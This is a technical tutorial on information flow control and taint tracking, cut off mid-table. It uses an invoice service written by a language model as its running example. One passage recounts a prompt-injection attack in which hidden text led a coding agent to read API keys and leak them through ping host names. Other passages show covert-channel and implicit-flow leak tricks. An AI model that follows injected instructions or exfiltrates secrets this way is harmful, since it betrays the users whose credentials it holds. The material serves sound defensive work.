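# Information flow control and taint tracking: limiting what untrusted code can do with secrets

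## Why access rights do not stop a program from leaking what it may read

Information flow control (IFC) techniques enforce rules on where data, and anything a program computes from it, may go. Taint tracking, a lighter technique, marks data from chosen sources and follows the mark through copies and computations, but usually not through the branches a program takes. Both address a gap left by file permissions and sandboxes, which control which files a program can open and which machines it can contact, but not what it does with a file's contents afterwards. The gap matters most for untrusted code, meaning code that a security claim does not rely on. Such code may be buggy, hostile, or simply code that nobody has read.

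The usual rule for granting permissions is least privilege, which gives a program only the access rights its job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In the first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they ask that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of programs a reviewer must audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. If only one program in fifty may read a secret, a reviewer looking for a leak of that secret can skip the other forty-nine, but least privilege does not help the reviewer check the one that may read it.

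Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this gap when they classified protection systems by the kinds of control each could express. In addition to schemes that control the release of data, they described one that controls its use after release, which they called "putting strings on information". For example, a taxpayer may give income figures to a tax adviser on the condition that the adviser not pass them on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Such computer systems were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete. One they named, the ADEPT time-sharing system, gave each output file the highest classification the program had encountered during its run.

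### An invoice service in a perfect sandbox

A hypothetical company runs an invoice service with 20,000 lines of code. A language model wrote all of it, and nobody at the company has read it. The service reads customer records, calculates what each customer owes, and charges them through an outside payment provider, using a secret payment key to identify itself. It is not allowed to contact any other machine. It also writes a status log that anyone can read.

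Least privilege gives this service four rights: read the records, read the key, connect to the payment provider, append to the log. Suppose that a sandbox enforces exactly these rights and has no flaws. Somewhere in the 20,000 lines are these two:

```
k := read(payment_key)
append(status_log, k)
```

The sandbox checks the read and then the append, and allows both. The key is now public, although the service never exceeded its rights.

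Tighter rights do not obviously help, because the service needs the key to charge customers and the log to show whether last night's run worked. Splitting the program helps more. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a "protected subsystem", a set of programs that alone can touch certain data and that others can call only at fixed entry points. The company could put the key in a small subsystem that makes charges on request, so that most of the 20,000 lines never handle it. A reviewer should want that split in any case. But a split does less to protect the customer records, because some program must read them to compute invoices, and whatever program reports on the run must receive information from that one.

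*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of work, shows why relying on access control alone is circular. To protect a file this way, its owner must already know which programs will not leak its contents and grant access only to those, but access control provides no way to identify them. Firewalls and encryption have similar limits. A firewall that allows traffic to the payment provider allows it regardless of what it contains, and encryption protects data only until a program decrypts it.

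Such leaks also happen in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack began with prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in the data it reads. Text hidden in a code file led the agent to read secrets such as API keys and then run `ping`, a network test that needed no human approval. The secrets were part of the host name given to `ping`, so looking up its address sent them to the attacker's server. The paper counts this as a failure of least privilege as well as of information flow, because the agent did not need constant access to every shell command with unrestricted arguments. Narrower rights might have stopped this attack, but they would not stop the invoice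 service from leaking its key, because the service needs access to both the key and the log.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a borrowed program so that it cannot pass its caller's data to anyone else. He assumed that the system already blocks all unauthorized access. The program can still harm its caller by doing the job badly or by leaking the input to the program's owner. Bad work produces wrong results, which the caller can see, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. An invoice service that gives away the key can still produce correct invoices, so inspecting them will not expose the leak.

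Lampson listed several ways a program can leak data it is allowed to read. A program with memory can keep the data until the program's owner next calls it. It can write to a file that the owner may read, or send a message to the owner's process. It can also encode data in the bill for its services. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but reducing it to zero takes more far-reaching measures. If the system refuses to open a file that another program has open, the program can signal one bit at a time by opening and closing a file that another program keeps trying to open. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the slowdown. That channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but a suitable code gets the data through as long as the effect on the machine's speed is not zero.

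He sorted these into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were never meant to carry information at all. The invoice service has all three. Its status log is a storage channel. Its payment requests are a legitimate channel, like the bill. They have to go out, and a free-text reference field could carry a customer's home address along with the charge. Its effect on the load of a shared machine is a covert channel.

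A totally isolated program, which keeps nothing between calls and calls no other program, cannot leak, but it can do very little. Lampson therefore let a confined program call other programs if each of them is either trusted or also confined. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the caller determines what goes into them. For instance, the caller would work out the bill from the vendor's published price rules, and the operating system would slow the program down or generate spurious disk traffic until its visible load matched what the caller had specified. Where masking takes too many resources, one can settle for limiting how many bits escape. These rules are attractive because nobody has to read the confined program, but they are blunt, because the program can keep no data between calls, whether secret or not.

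### Denning's answer: data that moves only upwards

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) tracked the flow of data instead. Every object that can hold information, from a file down to a single variable, has a label, which Denning calls a "security class". A label is a tag on data that records who may read it or what has influenced it. A flow policy defines which sinks the data from each source may reach. A source is a point where labelled data enters the program, and a sink is a point where data leaves it or causes an effect. Denning expresses the policy as a relation between labels, in which A → B means that data with label A may flow into an object with label B.

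The invoice service needs two tags, *cust* for customer data and *key* for the payment key. Each label is a set of tags. The two sources are the customer records, labelled {cust}, and the key file, labelled {key}. The two sinks are the status log, labelled with the empty set { }, and the connection to the payment provider, labelled {cust, key}. Data may move only to a place whose label includes all of the data's tags. Denning uses the same scheme, with medical, financial and criminal records as the tags.

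When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A payment request built from an amount owed and the key has the label {cust, key}, so it can go to the provider but not to the log. An ordering in which any two labels have a join is called a lattice.

Denning based the argument for this structure on what programs can do. If a policy permits copying *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it must also permit copying *a* to *c*, because a program could do that in two steps anyway. Likewise, a policy that permits `c := a + b` must also permit `c := a`, because a program could set *b* to zero and get the same result. So the label of a result has to lie at or above the labels of everything that went into it. Under these conditions, a sequence of operations respects the order if each operation does.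 A checker can therefore go through a program step by step without knowing what the program is for, which is what makes it conceivable to run code that no person has read.

The steps include more than copying. An explicit flow copies or computes with data, as `append(status_log, k)` does. An implicit flow reveals data through which branch the program takes. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give a two-statement example in which *x* is either 0 or 1:

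```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

At the end *y* equals *x*, although no statement copies *x* anywhere. When *x* is 1 the branch does not even run, and *y* still gives the value away. The invoice service can publish its key by the same trick:

```
for each bit b of the key:
    if b = 1 then append(status_log, "retry")
    else append(status_log, "ok")
```

Leaking a 256-bit key takes 256 ordinary-looking log lines, and a search of the log for the key finds nothing. The constants "retry" and "ok" are harmless in themselves. Denning's rule catches the loop because it also compares the label of the condition with the label of every object that the branches write to. The condition has the label {key} and the log has the empty label { }, so the flow is illegal.

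No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether a forbidden flow can occur. Denning and Denning give the example `if f(x) halts then y := 0`, where deciding whether a flow can occur would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible. Their checker instead tests an easier property, whether the program text specifies a forbidden flow, even in a branch that can never run. It therefore rejects some harmless programs. For someone who wants to run a program without reading its code, this is the better kind of error, because it inconveniences the programmer rather than exposing the secret.

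Denning's model is more flexible than Lampson's rules because it lets the service remember non-confidential data from one call to the next. It also covers less, because Denning left out covert channels such as system load. She concluded that a practical system needs both flow control and access control. In the invoice service, the sandbox limits the program to two sinks, the log and the provider connection. Flow rules for those two would do little to prevent leaks if the program could open a third sink.

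### Noninterference

Labels and joins are meant to enforce noninterference, which means that changing secret inputs changes nothing a public observer can see. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined this property for a machine with several users. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes the outputs the second group sees.

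For a single program the convenient form compares two runs. Write *p* for the public inputs, *s* for the secret inputs, and *L(p, s)* for everything that a public observer sees of the run. A deterministic program satisfies noninterference if

L(p, s₁) = L(p, s₂)  for all p, s₁ and s₂.

If the invoice service does not leak its key through its log, running it once with the real key and once with a random one, with everything else unchanged, must produce identical logs. The "retry" loop fails this test at the first bit where the keys differ.

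Because the formula compares pairs of runs, nobody can confirm that it holds by watching a single run. Sabelfeld and Myers stress that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible executions, so a clean log from one run is weak evidence. The formula also rules out only leaks through what *L* covers. If *L* covers the text of the log but not the time at which each line appears, a service that waits one second for every 1 in the key satisfies the formula but still leaks information about the key to anyone who can time the lines.

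In another respect, noninterference is too strict. The company wants its log to read "412 invoices sent", but noninterference forbids this because the number depends on the customer records. Allowing it requires declassification, a deliberate exception that lets secret data, or something computed from it, be treated as less secret. The place in the code where this happens is called a release point. If the release point removes only the *cust* tag, the key still cannot get out through it. But unread code could pass it one customer's debt instead of the count, and the log would show a plausible number.

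### The mirror image: integrity

The machinery that protects confidentiality can also protect integrity when applied in reverse, an observation that Sabelfeld and Myers credit to Kenneth Biba. It then keeps out data from the wrong sources, rather than keeping data from flowing to the wrong destinations. In the formula, *s* becomes the untrusted input and *L* the trusted output, so changing what an untrusted party supplies must not change the results that the company relies on. Integrity also has a deliberate exception, called endorsement, which lets untrusted data count as trusted.

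| | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The label says | who may read the data | what has influenced the data |
| The policy forbids flows from | secret sources to public sinks | untrusted sources to trusted sinks |
| A forbidden flow in the invoice service | the payment key to the status log | a customer's typed comment to the amount charged |
| An exception in the invoice service | declassification: the count of invoices goes to the log | endorsement: a typed quantity counts as trusted after a range check |

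Integrity does not exactly mirror confidentiality, as Sabelfeld and Myers also point out. A program can damage integrity without any outside influence by computing the wrong result. If the invoice service applies the wrong tax rate, every invoice is wrong even though no untrusted data has moved and the flow policy holds. Ruling out such errors requires proving the program correct. This is Lampson's first injury, in which the service does its job badly, and a reviewer who stops reading the code because a flow policy is in place has no protection against it.

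### What a reviewer might leave unread

A flow policy changes which code has to be reviewed. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the code and policy that must be correct for the security claim to hold. For AI agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in the TCB the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor that permits or rejects each action. With IFC, the TCB also includes the labels and the machinery that propagates them. It excludes the model. For the invoice service, the TCB consists of the operating system, the sandbox, the flow checker, the labels on two sources and two sinks, and the code at every release point.

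Somebody has to read those parts with care. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that flaws in a protection mechanism do not show up in normal use, so the mechanism must be inspected line by line and be small enough to allow it. The exchange is worthwhile if the policy and the release points are easier to judge than the code they stand in for. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that security policies are in general "very simple", but this was an expectation about policies, not a finding about reviewers. They also held that only the last step, verifying a model of the system against the policy, is purely mathematical, and that working out what a community of users needs comes first. The invoice policy above already has a hole that such verification would not reveal. Because it puts {cust, key} on the provider connection, the service may send the provider every customer's address even when enforcement works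 flawlessly.

The alternative is to read all the code. Sabelfeld and Myers called manual analysis of information flow infeasible because modern systems are so complex. That is too strong for a service of 20,000 lines, which a patient team could read once. But a language model can rewrite the service in an afternoon, and the team would then have to read it again.

Suppose a reviewer wants to check that the payment key and the customer records influence the status log only through what the release points let out. The reviewer can safely skip a line of code if this claim would still hold after an adversary replaced that line with any other code that the enforcement allows to run. Which of the 20,000 lines pass this test, and what must be true of the policy, the labels, the release points and the enforcement mechanism for them to pass?

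## Writing the flow policy: sources, sinks and labels

A reviewer can skip those lines only after someone has written the flow policy. The policy writer decides whether to treat the code as careless or hostile, lists the secrets and every way data can leave the program, chooses a label system, assigns the labels, and sets a default for unlabeled data. The enforcement mechanism does not check these decisions, so a mistake in any of them is a flaw in the TCB.

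### Careless code and hostile code

Careless code leaks by accident, for example when a leftover debugging line writes a whole customer record to the log. Hardly anyone would write the "retry" loop by mistake, so a policy against carelessness can often cover only explicit flows and the obvious sinks. Hostile code uses any path the policy leaves open, so a policy against it must also cover implicit flows and less obvious sinks.

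Two parties can make different assumptions about the same program. Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* gives the example of Bob, who wants to prepare his tax form with WebTax, a program that a firm called Preparer built around a secret database. Bob has to assume that WebTax may steal his tax data. Preparer does not expect a program it wrote to steal the database, but a bug could still leak it.

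A reviewer may skip a line of code only if the security claim would still hold even after an adversary rewrote that line. Reviewers therefore treat the invoice service's code as hostile when deciding which lines to skip, even though the company has no particular reason to suspect it.

Even a policy against hostile code has to exclude some attacks and trust some components. Ernst, Just and colleagues, in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store*, built a checker called IFT for Android apps whose developers may be malicious. They excluded phishing, denial of service, and side channels such as timing and battery drain, and they trusted the operating system, the checker itself and the annotations on unverified libraries. For AI agents, the attacker may be someone other than the developer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow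 Control*, trust the user's messages and the agent's configuration, and assume that an attacker can tamper with the data the agent's tools fetch from untrusted sources.

### Listing the secrets and the ways out

A platform's permission list is a natural starting point for listing sources and sinks, but it is usually too short. Android had 145 permissions when Ernst and colleagues built IFT, and they added 26 more sources and sinks, including the clipboard, random numbers, the system log, and the accelerometer, which can reveal what the user is physically doing. An IFT policy is a list of pairs such as RECORD_AUDIO → FILESYSTEM, which means audio may go to the file system. IFT forbids any flow not on the list.

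Five companies had been paid to write Trojans that would get past IFT, so Ernst and colleagues could measure what the shorter list would have missed. In 17 of the 47 apps with a malicious flow, the flow was visible only with the added sources and sinks. One of these apps was a news reader that had a legitimate reason to vibrate the phone when a new item arrived, but also vibrated it at random. Nobody could have specified that second flow without a name for random numbers. The shorter list also omitted the log, which apps could write to without an Android permission, and six apps sent it sensitive data.

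A listed sink can also be too broad to separate legitimate flows from malicious ones. Another 11 of the 47 apps were detected only when the policy named particular destinations. One of them was supposed to send the phone's location to maps.google.com, but it also sent the location to maps.google-cc.com. A policy containing LOCATION → INTERNET allows both flows, because INTERNET includes the attacker's server. IFT lets the policy writer specify INTERNET("maps.google.com") instead.

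Files need special care because a program can both write to them and read from them. If the invoice service may keep a scratch file, and data read from that file counts as public, the service can write the key to the file, read it back, and log it. IFT therefore requires a policy that allows USER_INPUT → FILESYSTEM and FILESYSTEM → INTERNET to also list USER_INPUT → INTERNET, so the auditor sees that user input can reach the internet. Narrower names also help. If user input goes only to a notes directory, and only files from a photo directory go to the internet, the policy has no such route to declare.

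The label on a sink also has to match who can read what comes out. Myers and Liskov give the example of a printer whose label must account for everyone who can pick up its output. If a company labeled an internal log as visible to staff only and then started forwarding it to an outside monitoring firm, every check would still pass. The policy also can't control what a recipient does with the data, so the payment provider has to be trusted or checked by other means.

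### Choosing a label system

Suppose that only the billing department and the payment provider may read the name of a customer, Ada, and that only the operations team and the provider may read the payment key. The table shows how five systems label a line of text that contains both.

| Label system | Ada's name | Payment key | Line containing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | secret | secret | secret |
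| Permitted readers | {billing, provider} | {operations, provider} | {provider} |
| Decentralized labels | {Ada: billing, provider} | {company: operations, provider} | {Ada: billing, provider; company: operations, provider} |
| Disjunction category labels | ⟨billing ∨ provider, Ada⟩ | ⟨operations ∨ provider, company⟩ | ⟨(billing ∨ provider) ∧ (operations ∨ provider), Ada ∨ company⟩ |
| Source-to-sink list | CUSTOMER → PROVIDER | KEY → PROVIDER | may go to PROVIDER only |

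All five keep the line out of a log that anyone can read. They differ in what else they can express.

A two-level scheme labels data as public or secret for confidentiality and as trusted or untrusted for integrity, which gives four possible labels. This is enough only when every secret may go to the same places. If the invoice service started emailing receipts, the policy would have to allow secret data in the emails so they could include Ada's name, and it would then allow the payment key as well.

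Labelling data with its **set of permitted readers** fixes this. The join of two labels is the intersection of the sets, because only someone who may read both inputs may read the result. In Costa and colleagues' example, data readable by A, B and C combined with data readable by B, C and D is readable by B and C. Before any data is sent, the checker confirms that everyone who can read the channel is in the data's set. This suits email and group chats, where the audience changes from message to message and the recipient list determines the sink's label. For integrity, the label is the set of people who may have influenced the data, and the join is the union.

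An intersection does not record whose restriction removed a reader. In the tax example, only Bob may read his data, and only Preparer may read the database. The intersection is empty, so nobody may read the finished tax form, and the label does not show whose permission Bob would need.

**Decentralized labels**, which Myers and Liskov designed for this situation, keep each party's rule separate. A label is a list of policies in the form *owner: readers*. Joining two labels combines their lists, and a person may read the data only if every policy on the list allows it. The tax form gets the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}. Nobody can read it yet, but code acting for Preparer can remove Preparer's policy, which leaves {Bob: Bob}. It cannot change Bob's policy. Except when an owner's policy is relaxed this way, a label may only get stricter, as when {Bob: Amy, Carl} becomes {Bob: Amy}.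 The model also needs a record of which users, groups and roles may act for which others. This record must be reviewed too, because a mistake in it can give someone access without any label changing.

**Disjunction category labels** write the restrictions as logical formulas instead. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Disjunction Category Labels*, pair a secrecy formula S with an integrity formula I. S states whose consent is needed to observe the data, and I states who created it or may modify it. The rules are:

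⟨S₁, I₁⟩ may flow to ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ if S₂ implies S₁ and I₁ implies I₂

join of ⟨S₁, I₁⟩ and ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ = ⟨S₁ ∧ S₂, I₁ ∨ I₂⟩

A public network has the label ⟨True, True⟩. "True" does not imply "billing ∨ provider", so Ada's name cannot go there. The formulas make some policies shorter. If Bob files taxes jointly with Alice, "Bob ∨ Alice" lets either of them see the result, whereas decentralized labels need an extra group for the couple. But Stefan and colleagues' labels do not separate owners from readers, so anyone named in a clause of the secrecy formula can also lift that clause's restriction. In the table, code running with the provider's authority could publish both Ada's name and the key. With decentralized labels, the provider could read them, but only Ada and the company could relax the rules.

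**Source-to-sink lists** are the easiest to read, and they catch flows that a list of permissions misses. One game in the app-store study had good reasons to read stored photos and to contact a server for its high scores, but none to upload the photos. IFT's lists could not set conditions on the path between source and sink, so the policy could not require encryption for the data that two of the Trojans sent out, which was supposed to be encrypted first.

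A list of allowed flows is of little use if people have to apply it by hand to each data store. Meta (2024) reports that it first combined checks at individual data stores with maps of where data travelled. At scale, this required auditing too many stores one by one, so it built Policy Zones, a flow control system that also controls how data is processed and transferred.

### A policy for the invoice service

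The invoice service has one owner and few sinks, so it can keep the sets of tags from Denning's model. The first version of the policy let customers' addresses go to the payment provider, which has no use for them, so addresses now get their own tag, *addr*.

```
SOURCES
customer name, amount owed     {cust}
customer address               {cust, addr}
customer's typed comment       {cust}              untrusted
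payment key                    {key}
clock, program constants       { }
any other source               {cust, addr, key}   untrusted

SINKS
connection to the provider     {cust, key}
  amount to charge             {cust, key}         trusted data only
status log                     { }
any other sink                 closed
```

Now suppose the unread code tries to log a customer's name together with the key:

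```
line := name + " " + k
append(status_log, line)
```

`line` has the label {cust, key}, the join of {cust} and {key}. The status log accepts only data with the label { }, so the checker rejects the write. An address in the free-text reference field of a payment request would have the label {cust, addr}, and the checker would stop it because the provider's label has no *addr*. The status message "412 invoices sent" still cannot go out without a release point.

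The new tag works only if the checker can label the parts of a record separately. If reading a customer record returns everything under a single label, that label has to be {cust, addr}, so even the amount owed can't reach the provider. Costa and colleagues let each field of a tool's result carry its own label for similar reasons.

Ernst and colleagues track program constants as a separate source, called LITERAL, because a malicious author chooses them. The invoice policy treats constants as trusted because almost any calculation of an amount uses some, so it cannot stop the service from charging every customer the same wrong sum. Constants can also leak a secret if the enforcement mechanism ignores branches, as in the "retry" loop.

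### Labels that depend on the row

One label for all customer data protects it from outsiders but not from other customers. If customers can log in to see their invoices, Ada's invoice has to be readable by Ada and not by Ben. Writing a separate label for each customer by hand is hopeless. Parker, Vazou and Hicks (2019), in *LWeb*, describe a framework of that name for web applications with a database, in which a column can take its label from another field in the same row. Their example is a table of friendships, where the two users named in a row may read the date of their friendship and only the administrator may change it. In the same notation, a table of invoices could look like this:

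```
Invoices         <⊥, Const Billing>
  account  Text  <⊥, Const Billing>
  amount   Int   <Const Billing ⊓ Field account, Const Billing>
```

The left half of each pair covers reading and the right half covers writing. A ⊥ on the left means that anyone may read. `Const Billing` means the billing department in every row. `Field account` means the holder of the account named in that row's `account` column, and ⊓ allows either party. So the same policy lets Ada and the billing department read the amount in Ada's row, but does not let Ada read the amount in Ben's row.

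The label on the first line protects the number of rows in the table, which anyone who can query the table may learn. If a column determines other labels, LWeb also requires that column to have the same label in every row, and that label may be no stricter than the table's. Customers can look up their own invoices only if the table's label lets them query it, and then they may also learn how many invoices there are and which account numbers appear. The company should therefore make sure that the account numbers reveal nothing by themselves.

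Keeping the rule next to the data also makes it harder to forget. Parker and colleagues used LWeb to rebuild a programming contest's website, which had 40 database tables. The old site's function for posting announcements never checked whether the user was an administrator, so anyone could post one. The announcements table now carries the label `<⊥, Const Admin>`, and insertion fails for anyone who isn't an administrator, whichever function attempts it. A reviewer can find that rule in one place instead of looking for a check in every function that adds a row.

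### Data that nobody labelled

Sooner or later a developer will add a column without labeling it. LWeb gives an unlabeled field `<⊥, ⊤>`, which lets anyone read it and requires no trust in whoever writes it. The agent system of Costa and colleagues similarly treats the user's first message as trusted and public by default. That is reasonable for "summarize my emails", but if a user pastes a password into the request, the checks will treat the password as public unless someone has chosen a different label.

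To be safe, a policy should give an unlabelled source the strictest label and let an unlabelled sink accept only public data. Myers and Liskov give a newly created output channel the label { }, so creating one cannot leak anything private. With tags, these defaults are easy to reverse because { } looks like the absence of a label on both sources and sinks. It is the strictest choice for a sink, but it declares a source's data public.

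The invoice policy blocks every sink it does not list and gives every unlisted source all three tags. If a developer adds a column for phone numbers, the service can read it but cannot send it anywhere. The first attempt to use it in a payment request fails, which prompts someone to label the column. Under a permissive default, the same change would work the first time, but the phone numbers could end up in the status log without any check failing.

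## Checking flows before the code runs

A static checker analyzes a program's text before the program runs to determine whether the program could break the flow policy. It covers every branch, including one that hostile code would take only on a certain date. Denning and Denning designed their checker as an addition to a compiler, which already goes through a program statement by statement to check data types and produce machine code. The program declares a fixed label for every variable and file, and the compiler compares these labels. The compiled program then needs almost no checks while it runs.

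Because the labels form a lattice, the compiler can check a statement that combines ten variables into one by joining their labels and making a single comparison. For a branch, it takes the greatest lower bound of the labels of everything the branch writes to, which for sets of tags is their intersection. If a branch of the invoice service writes to both the provider connection, labeled {cust, key}, and the status log, labeled { }, the intersection is { }, so the branch may depend only on a condition with no tags.

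### The program-counter label

The same check also works from the top down. King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, describe the standard method, in which the checker maintains a program-counter label, or *pc*. This label covers whatever an observer could learn from the fact that the program has reached the current line. It starts as { }, and every branch adds the label of its condition. With L(x) for the label of x, the two main rules are:

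```
x := e                   allowed if  pc ∪ L(e) ⊆ L(x)

if e then c1 else c2     allowed if  c1 and c2 are both allowed
                         with pc ∪ L(e) in place of pc
```

After the branch, *pc* returns to its earlier value, because the program reaches the next line whichever path it took. The branch rule also applies to loops, and the assignment rule also applies to writing to a file or a connection.

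Here is a fragment that the invoice service might run for each customer. The variable `req` has the declared label {cust, key}.

```
1  k := read(payment_key)
2  owed := read(amount_owed)
3  if owed > 0 then
4      req := make_request(owed, k)
5      send(provider, req)
6  append(status_log, "customer done")
```

| Line | *pc* | *pc* joined with the data | Label of the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
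| 1 | { } | {key} | `k`: {key} | allowed |
| 2 | { } | {cust} | `owed`: {cust} | allowed |
| 3 | { } | {cust} | none | *pc* becomes {cust} for lines 4 and 5 |
| 4 | {cust} | {cust, key} | `req`: {cust, key} | allowed |
| 5 | {cust} | {cust, key} | provider: {cust, key} | allowed |
| 6 | { } | { } | log: { } | allowed |

The checker accepts this version. Now indent line 6, so that it belongs to the branch:

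```
3  if owed > 0 then
4      req := make_request(owed, k)
5      send(provider, req)
6      append(status_log, "customer done")
```

At line 6, *pc* is now {cust} and the log's label is { }, so the checker rejects the program. The logged text has not changed, but anyone who watches the log while the service handles Ada's record can now tell whether Ada owes money. An honest programmer could easily write this version.

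Adding an `else` branch that appends the same text would close the leak, since the log would then get the same line for every customer. The checker would still reject the program because its rules compare labels rather than values, so it can't detect that the two branches do the same thing.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Denning and Denning proved that their compiler certifies a program only if the program specifies no forbidden flow. Their proof did not connect their definition of a flow to what an observer can find out. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) made that connection for a small language. It rewrote the rules as a type system, which gives each part of a program a type and rejects the program if the types do not fit together. The type of an expression is its label. A command has the type *τ cmd* if everything it assigns to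 has the label τ or a higher one. The condition and both arms of a branch must agree on one τ, which has the same effect as the program-counter label.

Their theorem compares two runs of a well-typed program *c*. One run starts with memory μ and ends with μ′, and the other starts with ν and ends with ν′. For any label τ:

if μ(x) = ν(x) for every x with L(x) ≤ τ, then μ′(x) = ν′(x) for every x with L(x) ≤ τ

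This is noninterference, where the public variables are those at or below τ. In the proof, if the condition of a branch or loop is public, both runs compute the same value for it and take the same path. If the condition is secret, the runs may take different paths, but the typing rules guarantee that neither path assigns to a public variable. Earlier proofs used a modified language in which every value carries a label at run time, so they had to assume those labels were right. Volpano and colleagues used the ordinary meaning of the language and needed no such assumption. *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System* (Snelting and Wasserrab, 2008) later gave a machine-checked proof for a simple language without threads.

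The theorem assumes a deterministic language. Adding a random number generator breaks the theorem, because two runs from the same memory can then end differently. The theorem also assumes that the language has no operation for declassification or endorsement. Volpano and colleagues considered adding an endorsement operation but concluded that it would invalidate the theorem. A program that declassifies data therefore needs some other guarantee.

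The theorem also covers only runs that finish, and only the final contents of memory. Consider this loop, in which `n` is public:

```
n := 0
while true do
    append(status_log, n)
    while n = owed do nothing
    n := n + 1
```

The inner loop depends on a secret but writes nothing, so the rules allow it. The program counts upwards in the public log and hangs when it reaches the amount Ada owes, so the last line of the log is her debt. This takes moments for an amount in cents but would take far too long for a 256-bit key. *A Dependently Typed Library for Static Information-Flow Control in Idris* (Gregersen, Thomsen and Askarov, 2019) excludes such programs by having the compiler accept untrusted code only if it can confirm that the code always terminates. Most checkers for everyday languages don't prevent leaks through termination or timing.

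### Checkers for working languages

**Jif** is a variant of Java in which types include labels, so a programmer writes `int{Public}` where Java has `int`. It builds on Myers and Liskov's decentralized labels and on *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (Myers, 1999). Jif does most of its checking at compile time, but some checks have to wait for labels that exist only at run time. Programmers have built substantial systems in Jif, including a mail client and Civitas, a remote voting system with over 13,000 lines of Jif code. But to use Jif, a company has to adopt a separate language and compiler, and few have.

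**Annotations on ordinary Java** avoid the new language. In IFT, the app-store checker that Ernst and colleagues built, a developer adds the label to an existing type:

```
@Source(LOCATION) @Sink(INTERNET) double loc;
```

The value of `loc` may come from the phone's location and may go to the internet. IFT checks that every annotation matches both the code and the flow policy, so the auditor does not have to trust the developer's annotations. If a developer marks location data as harmless, that annotation conflicts with the trusted one on the library function that reads the location. Developers wrote about 6 annotations per 100 lines of code.

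IFT also handles a problem Denning and Denning found with library procedures. With fixed labels, a sorting procedure has to accept the most secret data anyone might sort, so its results are always labeled secret, even for a list of public numbers. They suggested restricting such procedures so that their results depend only on their inputs and public data, then checking each call separately. Similarly, an IFT annotation can give a procedure's result the same sources as its argument. IFT was tested on 57 Trojans written by people who had its source code and design documents. It detected 82% of them, and 96% of those whose malicious behavior involved information flow.

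**Cocoon** (Lamba, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) is a Rust library that works with the standard compiler. It wraps each secret in a type, `Secret`, that carries the secret's label. Code can open the wrapper only inside a marked "secret block", which also has a label. The block can read secrets at or below its label, and everything it produces gets that label. It cannot write to a file, a socket or an ordinary variable, so a branch that depends on a secret cannot reveal it through a public write.

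Enforcing this in an unmodified language is hard because ordinary-looking code can have hidden effects. In Rust, even `a + b` can run arbitrary code if someone has redefined `+` for the type of `a`. For each secret block, Cocoon therefore generates a second copy that never runs. In the copy, it replaces `+` with a version that works only on built-in types, so a program that uses a redefined `+` in a secret block fails to compile. Lamba and colleagues added Cocoon to a Spotify client and to Servo, a browser engine, to protect one secret value in each, and measured no effect on running speed. They don't prove that Cocoon is correct, and they point out that such proofs exist only for toy languages.

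Cocoon has two drawbacks for the invoice service. First, it treats every file and connection as untrusted, so the program has to declassify the payment key before sending it to the provider. The same call would let the program write the key to the log, so a reviewer would have to read each of those calls and follow the value to its destination. Second, Cocoon relies on the programmer to wrap data that comes from files. Code that nobody has reviewed could open the key file itself and leave the key unwrapped, so a small trusted module would have to read the file and hand out only the wrapped key.

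In the library that Gregersen and colleagues built, untrusted code has no direct access to input and output. This is practical in Idris because the language, like Haskell, separates computations with side effects from those without. Idris also lets a type depend on a value, so the type of a password-lookup function can specify that the result belongs to the user whose name is passed to it. Cocoon's labels are fixed when the program compiles and cannot express such a dependency.

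In *Paralegal* (Adam, Zech and colleagues, 2025), privacy engineers write policies that refer to markers such as `user_data`, and developers, who know the code, attach the markers to types and functions. Paralegal then builds a dependence graph of the Rust program. Each node is a value at a particular point in the program, and each edge means that one value depends on another, through either data or a branch. Paralegal checks a policy by looking for paths in this graph.

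One example is a bug in Plume, a blogging application that failed to delete users' comments when they deleted their accounts. The engineer's first policy required all user data to reach something marked `deletes`. The developer could not place that marker, because one function in Plume prepares a deletion query and another executes queries of every kind. The engineer and developer then rewrote the policy so that each type of user data must reach a deletion query and the query must reach the function that executes it. Comments had no such path, so Paralegal reported an error. A noninterference checker would not have found this bug, because noninterference only forbids flows and never requires them.

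In eight Rust web applications, Paralegal would have caught five known bugs, and it found two new ones. Adam and colleagues also applied it to more than 1,000 commits from two and a half years of one application's history. The markers rarely changed and the policy never needed to change, which is some evidence that a policy can stay valid as the code changes. But if a developer leaves `user_data` off the type for comments, Paralegal doesn't check comments. It is therefore better suited to catching careless mistakes than to stopping malicious code, unless someone other than the code's author places or checks the markers.

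### False alarms

The main drawback of static checking is that it rejects harmless code. King and colleagues measured this with JLift, a tool that extends Jif's checker to follow flows through whole programs in ordinary Java. They ran it on three login methods and three cryptographic routines from two libraries, where they expected real leaks through branches. JLift raised 887 alarms. They checked the alarms by hand and found that 725 (82%) concerned paths the program could never take.

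| Cause of the alarm | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 17 | 0 |
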